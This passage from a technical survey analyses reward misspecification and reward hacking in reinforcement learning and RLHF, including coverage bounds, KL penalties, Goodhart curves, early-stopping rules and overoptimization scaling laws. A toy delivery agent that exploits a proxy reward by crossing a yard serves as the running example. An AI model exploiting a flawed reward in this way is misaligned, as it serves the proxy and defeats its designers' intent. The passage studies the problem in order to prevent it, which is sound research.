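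|Ĵ(π) − J0(π)| ≤ √(Σ F(s, a)² / D(s, a)) × √(Σ D(s, a) (R̂(s, a) − R0(s, a))²).

The second factor is the root mean squared error on the data. The first factor measures coverage, and equals 1 when the policy's behavior matches the data. It grows as the policy moves towards actions that are rare in the data. If the policy takes an action that never occurs in the data, this factor is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

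For the policy that always crosses the yard, the first factor is √(1/0.001), or about 31.6, and the second is √(0.001 × 25), or about 0.158. Their product is 5, which equals the gap between the learned return of 5 and the true return of 0. Applying the inequality to the best policy as well gives a bound on regret, and adds only 0.17 because the lawful route is common in the data.

In RLHF, the data can differ from deployment in the prompts, the responses or both. Tang and colleagues show that the coverage factors for prompts and responses multiply, so a factor of 10 for each allows 100-fold amplification. They also note that one usually can't determine the squared error from comparisons between outputs, because it is defined relative to the unknown true reward.

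Better learning methods can't eliminate the problem. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret for any method that learns from a fixed data set with a given coverage budget. In the worst case, some regret remains because the learned reward can't express the true one, and some because the amount of data is limited.

### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which should limit distribution shift. Fluri and colleagues prove that even with this kind of regularization, a learned reward can still have small test error and lead to large regret. The guarantees that staying near a reference policy does provide depend on how strong the penalty is and how closeness is measured.

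A model in Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), *How to post-train on a surrogate*, shows how a penalty can fail. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training maximizes the expected learned reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. The optimal policy gives each output y a probability proportional to

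π_ref(y) · exp(β R̂(y)).

The reference policy almost always produces a good output, with a true reward of 0. With probability p it produces one of K bad outputs, each with a true reward of −1. The learned reward is 0 for the good output and m for every bad one. Its mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is p(1 + m)², but after training the probability of a bad output is

p·exp(βm) / (1 − p + p·exp(βm)).

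With p = 0.001, m = 1 and β = 10, the mean squared error is 0.004, and training raises the probability of a bad output from 0.1 per cent to 96 per cent. The penalty grows slowly as the policy puts more probability on a rare output, while the exponential term multiplies that output's probability by about 22,000 before normalization.

Collecting more labels from the reference policy is an inefficient remedy. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that a label corrects the learned reward only for the output it describes. With K = 1,000 and the numbers above, their theorem implies that even after 1.8 million labels from the reference policy, there is a 95 per cent probability that the trained model would produce bad outputs at least a fifth of the time. They propose labelling outputs from an "envelope" distribution instead. It gives each output a probability proportional to the highest that output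 could have after training on any reward within a chosen distance of the current one. About 20,000 labels from the envelope are enough to correct every bad output with 95 per cent probability.

The contrast would be smaller for a reward model that generalizes from one bad output to similar ones. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to the current learned one, which the paper concedes one typically cannot verify. Even so, in the paper's experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, recalibrating on envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while recalibrating on the base model's own samples did not.

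Best-of-n selection, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, also amplifies errors, without any further training. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites earlier results that the selected output has a higher learned reward than a fresh one with probability n/(n + 1), while regret can grow roughly as √n for a fixed reward-model error. If the delivery agent samples 1,000 options from the past distribution and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, it crosses the yard 63 per cent of the time.

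### Errors that gradient training may never reach

Bounds on optimal policies assume that training finds the misjudged action. Policy-gradient methods, which are usually used to train language models, change the policy in small steps that make high-scoring outputs more likely. An output's own contribution to each step is proportional to its current probability, so rare outputs have little influence even when their learned reward is high.

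Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, make this precise for a simplified policy with a single prompt, exact gradients and a fixed vector of features for each output. Suppose the learned and true rewards differ only on a set of outputs, by at most Δ, and no feature vector is longer than B. If the set's initial probability is at most

2η / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

then until time T the policy stays within η of the one that the true reward would have produced, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any set of outputs). With Δ = 0.5, B = 1 and η = 0.01, this requires an initial probability below about two in a million for T = 1, and below one in ten billion for T = 2. The guarantee therefore covers only short training or extremely rare outputs.

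The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Suppose the delivery agent trains on proxy A, with rewards divided by 10, a separate parameter for each option, and the past distribution as its starting policy. By a rough calculation from the training equations, abandonment falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent in about 35 units of time, but the agent takes more than a million to become more likely to choose the yard than the lawful route. In between, it mostly takes the lawful route, which the learned reward ranks second and the true reward ranks first. This protection would be weaker in a neural network that represented the two routes similarly, because training that made the lawful route more likely could also make the yard more likely.

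Getting stuck on a second-best output is normally a disadvantage, and it is the basis for the paper's classification of reward errors:

- **Harmful:** a high learned reward for a bad output can cause reward hacking. Even a middling one can stall training if the bad output starts out more likely than the best one.
- **Benign:** an error usually matters little if the output is initially very rare, or if its learned reward is below the initial average and it isn't the best output.
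- **Beneficial:** a learned reward that is too low for a mediocre but common output can speed up training by steering the policy past it.

In one simulation, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. A policy trained on these true rewards concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled. Lowering the mediocre output's reward to −1 led the policy directly to the best output. An inaccurate reward can thus produce better results than the true one when training time is limited.

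Shang and colleagues then tested whether the classification improves predictions about real training. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. The standard measure, ranking accuracy, is how often a reward model scores the preferred output highest. Their "harm-aware" version does not count a wrong ranking as an error when the rejected outputs all score below the policy's initial average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help, so errors on rare outputs were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted the gain poorly in these experiments.

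### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward from the behaviour of a person or other agent, rather than from ratings. It needs a behavioural model, a function f that gives the policy an agent would follow under each reward. In one common model, the agent acts optimally. In another, Boltzmann rationality, it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected discounted reward for taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. In a third, maximal causal entropy, the agent seeks reward but also values randomness in its choices.

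Skalse and Abate analyse how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the behavioural model f is wrong. Let g be the process that actually produces the behaviour. Then f is ε-robust to g if R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂) or f(R₁) = f(R₂), where the distance is the halved STARC distance from the last section. The definition also requires that f differ from g and be able to produce every policy that g produces.

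They prove two results about small mistakes in the model's parameters:

*Wrong discount: suppose f assigns the same policy to any two rewards that differ by potential shaping with the discount it assumes. If it assumes γ₁ and the agent uses a different γ₂, f is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, in any environment where actions can affect the next state.*

*Wrong transitions: suppose f assigns the same policy to any two rewards that differ by S′-redistribution with the transitions it assumes. If these differ at all from the transitions the agent uses, f is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.*

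All three common models satisfy both invariance conditions. The size of the mistake doesn't matter, nor does the choice of discount or transitions used to measure the distance.

For example, suppose an agent can go straight to a customer for a reward of 1 or stop at a depot on the way and earn nothing. The agent's discount is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.90. Adding 180 to the reward for reaching the depot and subtracting 200 from the reward for leaving it has no net effect at a discount of 0.90, since 180 − 0.90 × 200 = 0, so the learner cannot tell the modified reward from the original. At a discount of 0.89, the same changes make the detour worth 180 − 0.89 × 200 = 2, more than the direct route. If the learner's discount were wrong by only 0.001, changes ten times as large would have the same effect.

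Errors in the assumed transition probabilities can have a similar effect. Suppose the learner assumes that an action leads to each of two states with probability 0.50, but the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. If the reward is 100 for reaching the first state and −100 for reaching the second, the action's expected reward is 0 under the learner's assumption but actually 2.

The threshold of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Adding a very large change of this kind to a reward gives one new reward, and subtracting the same change gives another. These two rewards look identical under one assumption but order policies in almost opposite ways under the other. The distance between them is close to 1, so any reward the learner returns must be at least about 0.5 from one of them.

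### What a distance of 0.5 means

A halved distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the projected rewards. A trivial reward is at most 0.5 from any other reward, so a learner could guarantee 0.5 by ignoring the behaviour and returning zero reward everywhere. For the parameter mistakes above, the theorems rule out any worst-case guarantee below 0.5.

In the delivery example, the true yard penalty is 5. Replacing it with a penalty of 20.6 or a bonus of 34 gives a proxy at exactly this distance. Under each proxy, there are two policies with the same proxy return whose true returns differ by 80 per cent of the full range, so switching from the better to the worse loses that much. A fully optimizing agent still takes the lawful route under the excessive penalty, but it crosses the yard under the bonus.

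The theorems are worst-case results, in which a single pair of rewards is enough to violate robustness. In the depot example, exploiting a smaller error in the discount requires larger rewards. If no reward could exceed 10 in size, an error of 0.01 would change the value of the detour by at most 0.1, which could reverse only a close decision. A learner that prefers simple or small rewards may also never return the contrived reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

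Limiting only the size of the rewards doesn't protect against small errors in the observed policy. There is a proof that no continuous behavioural model is robust to such errors for any ε below 1. If an agent is almost indifferent between its options, a reward and its negative both lead to nearly random behaviour, so a tiny change in the observed action frequencies can switch the inference from one to the other. Requiring every reward to have the same length doesn't prevent this, because a large trivial component can account for the length.

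Under both Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, any error in the parameter that sets how random the agent is is harmless, because changing the parameter only rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar fact to prove a more positive result. If a reward near the true one fully explains the expert's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new dynamics about as well as the expert's own, apart from the usual estimation error. The theorem requires some randomness in the expert's choices. It doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because it assumes that the behaviour corresponds to a nearby reward, and a wrong discount or transition function can make that assumption false.

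Even with the right dynamics, the data must cover the relevant actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error of a recovered reward by the errors in estimating the agent's action probabilities and the long-run values of its actions. The bound multiplies the error in the probabilities by coverage coefficients and by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Observing an agent that almost never crosses yards therefore provides little evidence about how bad a crossing would be, just as rating its deliveries does.

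## Why true reward rises and then falls, and when to stop

A misjudged yard crossing does little harm until the agent starts choosing it often. Before then, training on the faulty reward may even help, because the agent also learns not to abandon parcels. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A Goodhart curve plots true return against optimization of the proxy in cases where true return rises and then falls. Karwowski and colleagues trace such curves to the shape of the polytope of visit counts and derive a rule for stopping training before true return falls.

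### Optimization pressure and drop height

To draw the curve, we need to measure how strongly the agent has optimized the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues use two of the behavioural models from the last section, each with a family of policies controlled by a number α > 0. In maximal causal entropy, α is the weight on the entropy (randomness) of the agent's choices. In Boltzmann rationality, β = 1/α. The optimization pressure is λ = e^(−α). When λ is near 0, the agent chooses almost uniformly at random, and as λ approaches 1, it comes to maximize the proxy alone.

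The delivery example has only one state, so the two families coincide. The table describes an agent trained on proxy A, which omits the yard penalty. To set the pressure, proxy A is divided by 15, the range of its returns, but the table gives returns in the original units.

| Pressure λ | Abandon | Lawful route | Yard | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.33 | −2.00 |
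| 0.5 | 11% | 42% | 47% | 2.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 42% | 57% | 4.48 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 35% | 65% | 4.65 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 21% | 79% | 4.79 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy return rises throughout, while the true return peaks near λ = 0.8. To compare such falls across tasks, Karwowski and colleagues rescale each reward so that the worst policy has a return of 0 and the best a return of 1. The normalized drop height is then

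max over λ of J0(π_λ) − J0(π₁),

where π_λ is the policy at pressure λ and π₁ is the policy at full pressure. In the example, the true return falls by 1.63 from its peak and its range is 14, so the drop height is 0.12. The measure is also positive if the true return falls from the outset, as it would for a proxy that is the negative of the true reward.

### How often the true return drops

Karwowski and colleagues looked for drops in four kinds of simulated environment:

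- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, where the agent moves between cells or waits;
- grids with a cliff along the bottom, where an agent next to the edge may slip and fall;
- environments with 2 to 512 states and randomly drawn transition probabilities;
- trees in which each action leads to a different branch.

For each environment they drew two random rewards. One was the true reward, and ten weighted averages of the two were the proxies, which ranged from close to the true reward to far from it. They also varied the discount factor and the share of reward values set to zero. They collected 30,400 data points, about half from each family of policies. The true return dropped in 19.3 per cent of cases.

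The paper's introduction claims that drops occur "with high probability", but the results section more accurately calls them common but not universal. The 19.3 per cent figure depends on the mix of proxies, since a proxy close to the true reward rarely causes a drop. Because the rewards were random, the figure does not estimate how often a carefully designed proxy would fail. The heights of the drops that did occur were roughly exponentially distributed, with many small drops and few large ones.

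Further experiments varied one feature at a time, mostly in random environments. Drops in true reward grew with the angle between the projected rewards, but the angle explained only 8 per cent of the variation in their size. For rewards at a right angle, the fitted line gives an average drop of about 3 per cent of the range. True reward also tended to peak later with closer proxies. Agents that gave more weight to distant rewards had slightly larger drops, and the number of states made no significant difference. The number of actions had a statistically significant effect, but the correlation was only −0.06, so it has almost no practical importance, although Karwowski and colleagues describe it as surprisingly significant.

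### How the path turns at a face of the polytope

The explanation starts from steepest ascent, a method that always changes the visit counts in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path. From a policy inside the polytope, the path takes these steps:

1. It runs straight in the direction of the projected proxy. If the angle θ between the projected rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too.
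2. It reaches a face of the polytope, where some visit count has fallen to zero and can fall no further.
3. It turns and follows the face in the direction that still raises the proxy return fastest. The true return may rise or fall along this new direction.
4. It turns again at each new face or edge, until no direction raises the proxy return.

For the delivery agent, the polytope is a triangle, and the projected proxy A is (−29/3, 13/3, 16/3). Starting from the uniform policy, the agent therefore shifts probability from abandoning parcels to the two routes, with slightly more going to the yard. It reaches an edge of the triangle when the probability of abandonment hits zero. After that, it can raise the proxy return further only by moving probability from the lawful route to the yard.

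| Point on the path | Abandon | Lawful route | Yard | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.33 | −2.00 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0 | 0.483 | 0.517 | 4.52 | 1.93 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The true return peaks at 1.93 here, compared with 1.63 in the earlier table. The entropy path bypasses the corner, so it has already moved some way towards the yard by the time abandonment becomes rare.

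A short calculation shows when the first turn lowers the true return. Let n be the direction that points straight out of the face, a the angle between n and the projected proxy, and b the angle between n and the projected true reward. At the face, the agent loses the part of its motion that lies along n. Removing that part from the proxy's direction leaves a direction in which the true return falls exactly when

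cos θ < cos a · cos b.

Since cos b is at most 1, this requires θ to be larger than a. Karwowski and colleagues state this weaker condition, which explains why a proxy close to the true reward is less likely to cause a fall. For proxy A, θ is 19.5 degrees, a is 3.4 degrees and b is 16.1 degrees. The true return falls because cos θ is 0.943, which is less than the 0.959 given by cos a cos b.

Proxy B, which has a penalty of 3, shows that the weaker condition is not sufficient. Its θ is 8.5 degrees and its a is 7.6 degrees, but the two sides are 0.989 and 0.952. After the turn, the agent switches from the yard to the lawful route, and the true return rises from 2.15 to 4.

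Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases along a steepest-ascent path. If one stretch were steeper than the stretch before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would be steeper than the earlier stretch. The polytope is convex, so it contains that line, which contradicts the choice of the steepest direction. For proxy A, the gain falls from 11.86 per unit on the first stretch to 0.71 on the second. As the gain shrinks, the path runs closer to a right angle with the proxy, so a smaller error in the proxy is enough to make the true return fall. More optimization is therefore riskier, although the theorem doesn't imply that the true return must fall.

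The timing can be very different in real training. The policy-gradient agent in the last section, which rarely crossed the yard at the start, took far longer to favour crossing. The polytope has the same edges for every algorithm, but the starting policy and training method determine which edges the agent reaches and how long it takes.

### When a reward within a known angle reverses a preference

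If the designer doesn't know the true reward but can bound its angle from the proxy, the main theorem identifies which policy changes could do harm. Here, F_A and F_B are the visit counts of two policies π_A and π_B, MR1 is the projected proxy, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length.

*Some reward R0 within an angle θ of R1 ranks π_A strictly above π_B if and only if*

(J1(π_B) − J1(π_A)) / ‖F_B − F_A‖ < sin θ · ‖MR1‖.

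The left side is the proxy gain per unit of movement from π_A to π_B. If it is large enough, the move does no harm under any reward within the angle. Otherwise, the move does harm under at least one of them.

The proof uses the angle between a reward and the direction of movement, F_B − F_A. A reward ranks π_A above π_B when this angle is more than 90 degrees. If the proxy's angle is φ, a reward within θ of the proxy can have an angle of up to φ + θ, which it reaches by tilting directly away from the movement. Some reward within θ of the proxy therefore ranks π_A above π_B exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. Multiplying both sides by ‖MR1‖ gives the inequality, because ‖MR1‖ cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of movement.

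Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but the formula is correct only up to 90. Beyond 90 degrees, every possible move lowers at least one allowed reward, yet the sine on the right side of the formula decreases as the angle grows.

In the delivery example, the length of the projected proxy A is 11.86 and sin θ is 0.334, so the threshold is their product, 3.96. Proxy A gains 11.86 per unit along the first stretch, well above the threshold. It gains only 0.71 per unit along the second, so some rewards within 19.5 degrees of proxy A decrease there, including the true reward.

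### The stopping rule

The resulting rule is to stop at the first policy from which the next step would raise the proxy return by less than sin θ · ‖MR1‖ per unit of movement. If θ bounds the angle, no earlier step can have lowered the true return, whatever algorithm produced the sequence of policies. For proxy A, the rule stops at the edge of the triangle, where the true return peaks at 1.93. The agent avoids the fall to 0 but still misses 2.07 of the attainable 4.

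The rule also stops training that would have ended well. With proxy B and an angle bound of 8.5 degrees, the threshold is 1.58, but the stretch along the edge gains only 1.41 per unit, so the rule stops at a true return of 2.15. Continuing would have raised it to 4. Proxy B is only 7.6 degrees from a reward with a yard penalty of 1, under which the two routes tie. A bound of 8.5 degrees therefore leaves open that the designers slightly prefer the yard.

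In describing the rule's pessimism, Karwowski and colleagues say that, beyond the stopping point, almost surely only one possible true reward would decrease. That is accurate only if the gain has just reached the threshold, and a sharp turn can take the gain far below it. For proxy A, about 41 per cent of the directions within 19.5 degrees favour the lawful route, so about 41 per cent of the possible true rewards would decrease on the second stretch.

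They also claim that the rule picks the policy with the best worst-case return in the sequence, provided the proxy gain per unit of movement keeps decreasing. But the theorem shows only that the return under some allowed reward falls at the next step. That reward may not be the one with the lowest return, so the worst case can still improve.

For example, if training on proxy A starts with 10 per cent abandonment, 80 per cent lawful route and 10 per cent yard, the rule stops when abandonment reaches zero, with the lawful route at 84.5 per cent. To compare the allowed rewards, we subtract each one's mean and scale the result to the length of the projected proxy. The lowest return among them is 2.2 at the stopping point, but it would be 4.6 if the agent continued to the mix of 48 per cent lawful route and 52 per cent yard. In this example, the claim does hold when training starts from the uniform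 policy.

The paper's pseudocode for the rule needs correcting before use. As printed, the loop continues while the gain is *at most* the threshold, but it should continue while the gain is *at least* the threshold. On proxy A, the printed version would stop before taking any steps. The corollary that states the rule also has a misprint. It sets the length of the projected true reward equal to the angle θ, but according to the surrounding text, the length should be an arbitrary fixed magnitude.

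Both errors appear in the 2023 preprint by Karwowski and colleagues and remain in the version published at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The published version corrects the wrong sign in the preprint's definition of drop height, but an appendix still has the old sign. There is also a mistake in an example with two states and two actions, in which one proxy causes a drop and another does not. Karwowski and colleagues write that the harmless proxy is farther from the true reward, but by the listed values it is the average of the true reward and the harmful proxy, so it must be closer.

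### The worst-case objective and the regret bound

Instead of stopping along a given path, the agent can search all policies for the one with the best worst-case return. Karwowski and colleagues show how to do this with a modified objective. Assume that every possible true reward lies within θ of the proxy, has the same projected length and has no component that adds the same amount to every policy's return. Split the projected visit counts into a part along the proxy and a part perpendicular to it. The best worst-case policy then maximizes

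J1(π) − tan θ · ‖MR1‖ · (length of the perpendicular part).

The agent earns the proxy return as usual but is penalized for any behaviour that the proxy does not directly reward. The penalty is zero when θ is zero and outweighs the proxy return as θ approaches 90 degrees. The worst-case return is concave because it is the minimum of many linear functions of the visit counts. Any local maximum is therefore also a global one, and an optimizer can't get stuck at an inferior solution.

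For proxy A with θ at 19.5 degrees, the penalty is 4.20 per unit. The best policy is a mix of 48 per cent lawful route and 52 per cent yard, which the stopping rule also selects from a uniform start. This mix lies exactly in the direction of the projected proxy, so it incurs no penalty. The method can't reach the lawful route alone because proxy A contains no information about the direction of its error.

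Karwowski and colleagues also bound the regret from stopping early. If the rewards have length 1 and steepest ascent has gone from π₀ to π_n, then

J0(π*) − J0(π_n) ≤ diameter − ‖F_n − F₀‖ cos θ,

where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two points in the polytope. The diameter limits how much true return there was to gain, and the last term is meant to measure how much the agent has already gained. The diameter may be hard to compute, but it is at most 2/(1 − γ).

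The bound is loose in the example. At the stopping point it is about 10.5, while the actual regret is 2.07. The calculation uses the triangle's diameter, √2, and multiplies by the length of the projected true reward, 10.2.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the true return rises by at least cos θ for every unit of distance from the start, which is certain only until the first turn. If the agent goes on to the yard, its distance from the start grows and the bound falls to 6.6, although the regret rises to 4. The inequality still holds in this case, but a designer shouldn't use the bound to compare policies after a turn, since it can fall when the agent does worse.

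### What stopping early costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the environments from the first experiment, using the entropy and Boltzmann policies to approximate steepest ascent. The rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it usually reached less true reward than full optimization. The table gives the losses in true reward for the entropy policies, and the average losses for the Boltzmann policies were within about two percentage points. "Path" is a set of grids in which one route between the corners carries no penalty.

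| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Path | 41% | 36% |
| Other grids | 29% | 21% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The effect of stopping early varied widely within each environment. In some cases it increased the true reward, by as much as 62 per cent, and in others it lost all or nearly all of the true reward. Losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

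Stopping pays off only if the avoided drop is large. Among the cases where full optimization caused a drop, the fitted relationship is

loss = 0.388 − 1.863 × drop height.

By this line, stopping early yields the same true reward as optimizing fully when the drop is about 21 per cent of the range. Smaller drops, where stopping early loses reward on average, were much more common. The line explains only 23 per cent of the variation, so it predicts individual cases poorly. It still supports Karwowski and colleagues' advice to use the method where avoiding a drop is essential. A designer who wants the highest average return would often do better to optimize fully.

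The guarantee also depends on the assumed angle. If the true reward is farther from the proxy than assumed, the rule may allow as large a drop as unrestricted optimization. Suppose a designer thinks proxy A is within 3 degrees of the true reward, when the angle is really 19.5 degrees. The threshold falls to 0.62. The second stretch gains 0.71 per unit, which is above the threshold, so the agent goes all the way to the yard. Assuming too large an angle is safe but can stop training earlier than necessary.

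Researchers can calculate the angle in simulations because they know the true reward. For other settings, Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning method and the amount of data, or from an expensive but trusted source such as expert judgement. Both approaches are difficult. The sampled estimates of STARC distance for the Reacher arm were too low for the worst proxy, and such an error would make the rule stop too late. Inverse reinforcement learning with a slightly wrong discount factor cannot guarantee an angle below 60 degrees in the worst case. A bound of 60 degrees would require every step to gain at least 87 per cent of the highest possible proxy gain per unit, so the rule would often stop at the first turn.

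A better use of the rule may be to decide when to gather more information. Karwowski and colleagues propose an algorithm that gets a better reward estimate whenever the next step becomes unsafe, then continues with that estimate and a smaller angle bound. They prove that it eventually reaches the best policy under the true reward if the angle bound shrinks to zero. In the delivery example, suppose that at the stopping point for proxy A the designer learns that a reward with a penalty of 4 is within 4.4 degrees of the true reward. Moving towards the lawful route now gains 2.12 per unit, above the new threshold of about 0.80, so the agent safely reaches the true optimum even though the designer hasn't learned that the exact penalty is 5.

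For large systems, the rule is hard even to compute, because it requires the length of a change in visit counts. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the counts from sample runs, but this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. A language model's states are partial texts, and a sample would miss almost all of them. Researchers studying language models have therefore measured Goodhart curves directly.

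### Goodhart curves in language models

Most later work builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). Human judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers replaced them with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. Finally, they optimized language models against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

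They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With the initial gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the curves:

- for best-of-n selection, R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the earlier uses of these letters. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β). The gold score returns to its starting value of zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and declines more slowly, in the sense that it returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the peak's KL divergence.

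Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then found that it still fitted at n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be exact near the start of optimization, because it implies an infinite slope there.

Larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. When the language model being optimized had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. There was also weak evidence that proxies with equal test error were equally robust to optimization, whatever their size. The worst-case theorems in the last section rule out a general guarantee of this, but the pattern may still be useful among similar models.

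Normally distributed error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting outputs with a higher proxy score then raises the expected gold score by a fixed fraction of the increase, equal to the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by half a point. The expected gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the observed decline requires a different noise distribution or another kind of failure. Candidates include heavy-tailed noise and a turn like the one in the delivery triangle.

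Later work found similar curves in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's outputs. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for output length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

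The pattern also appears in practice, where no gold model defines the true reward. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert describes runs in which the training reward keeps climbing while scores on downstream evaluations peak and then decline. He notes that the reward model's score can also improve on validation data, so checking with the same reward model would not reveal the problem.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. A policy learns from M comparisons and may move at most K from the base policy in KL divergence. Its expected gain in gold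 reward is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. A policy with a small KL budget can't concentrate much on the best responses, even if the data identify them perfectly. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which are candidates for a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy's expected reward can't exceed that of the best of those 2pM draws, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The bound implies that the KL budget should grow in line with log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's information unused, and a larger one exposes the policy to errors in the proxy with no further guaranteed gain.

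To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and raised M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, they fitted the peak gold reward to several functions of M:

| Function of M | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Logarithmic growth clearly fits the data better than growth in proportion to M or √M. For this proxy, the data don't distinguish √log M from log M, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. Either way, extra data brings diminishing gains. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by 40 per cent and roughly doubles log M, and with it the recommended KL budget.

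The theory explains why the curve rises and has a ceiling, but not why it falls. In the construction that nearly attains the bound, the proxy is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Any policy's expected proxy return therefore equals its expected gold return, so further optimization can't lower the gold return on average. Trained reward models don't have this property. The size and distribution of their errors determine how far a policy's proxy return can differ from its gold return within a given KL budget.

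## Keeping the policy near a reference policy

Designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind. Average speed, for example, is a sensible measure of traffic flow among human drivers. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues use this idea to define a reasonable proxy. From that definition they derive a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and the penalty comes with a guarantee. The protection from such a penalty depends on how it measures departure and on how large the proxy's rare errors can be.

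### Correlation under the reference policy

A proxy reward is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over state-action pairs drawn with probability proportional to the reference policy's visit counts. Such a proxy is hackable if one of its optimal policies has a lower true return than the reference policy.

This definition allows more proxies than strict hackability, which rules out almost every imperfect proxy. It still excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. It doesn't limit the proxy's error in places the reference policy never visits.

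Suppose the delivery company's current agent abandons the parcel 5 per cent of the time, takes the lawful route 90 per cent of the time and cuts across the yard 5 per cent of the time. Its true return is 3.1, and its return under proxy A, which omits the yard penalty, is 3.35. Under this agent, the true and proxy rewards have standard deviations of 3.13 and 3.07 and a correlation of 0.94. Proxy A is hackable despite this high correlation, because an agent that fully optimizes it always crosses the yard, which lowers the true return from 3.1 to 0.

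The correlation is high only because both rewards heavily penalize abandonment. If the reference policy never abandoned parcels, two options would remain. The rewards rank these in opposite orders, so the correlation would be −1.

### A lower bound on the true improvement

Let σ0 and σ1 be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy π_ref. Let Z0 and Z1 be the same rewards after subtracting each one's mean under π_ref and dividing by its standard deviation. Deriving the bound then takes three steps.

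1. Write Z0 = r Z1 + E. The remainder E has mean zero under the reference policy, is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance 1 − r².
2. Average both sides over the visit counts of a new policy π. The left side becomes the true improvement divided by σ0. The first term on the right becomes r times the proxy improvement divided by σ1.
3. Bound the average of E under π. Because E averages zero under π_ref, this average equals Σ (F − F_ref) E, where F and F_ref are the two policies' visit counts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ².

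Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new visit counts depart from the old:

χ² = Σ (F(s, a) − F_ref(s, a))² / F_ref(s, a).

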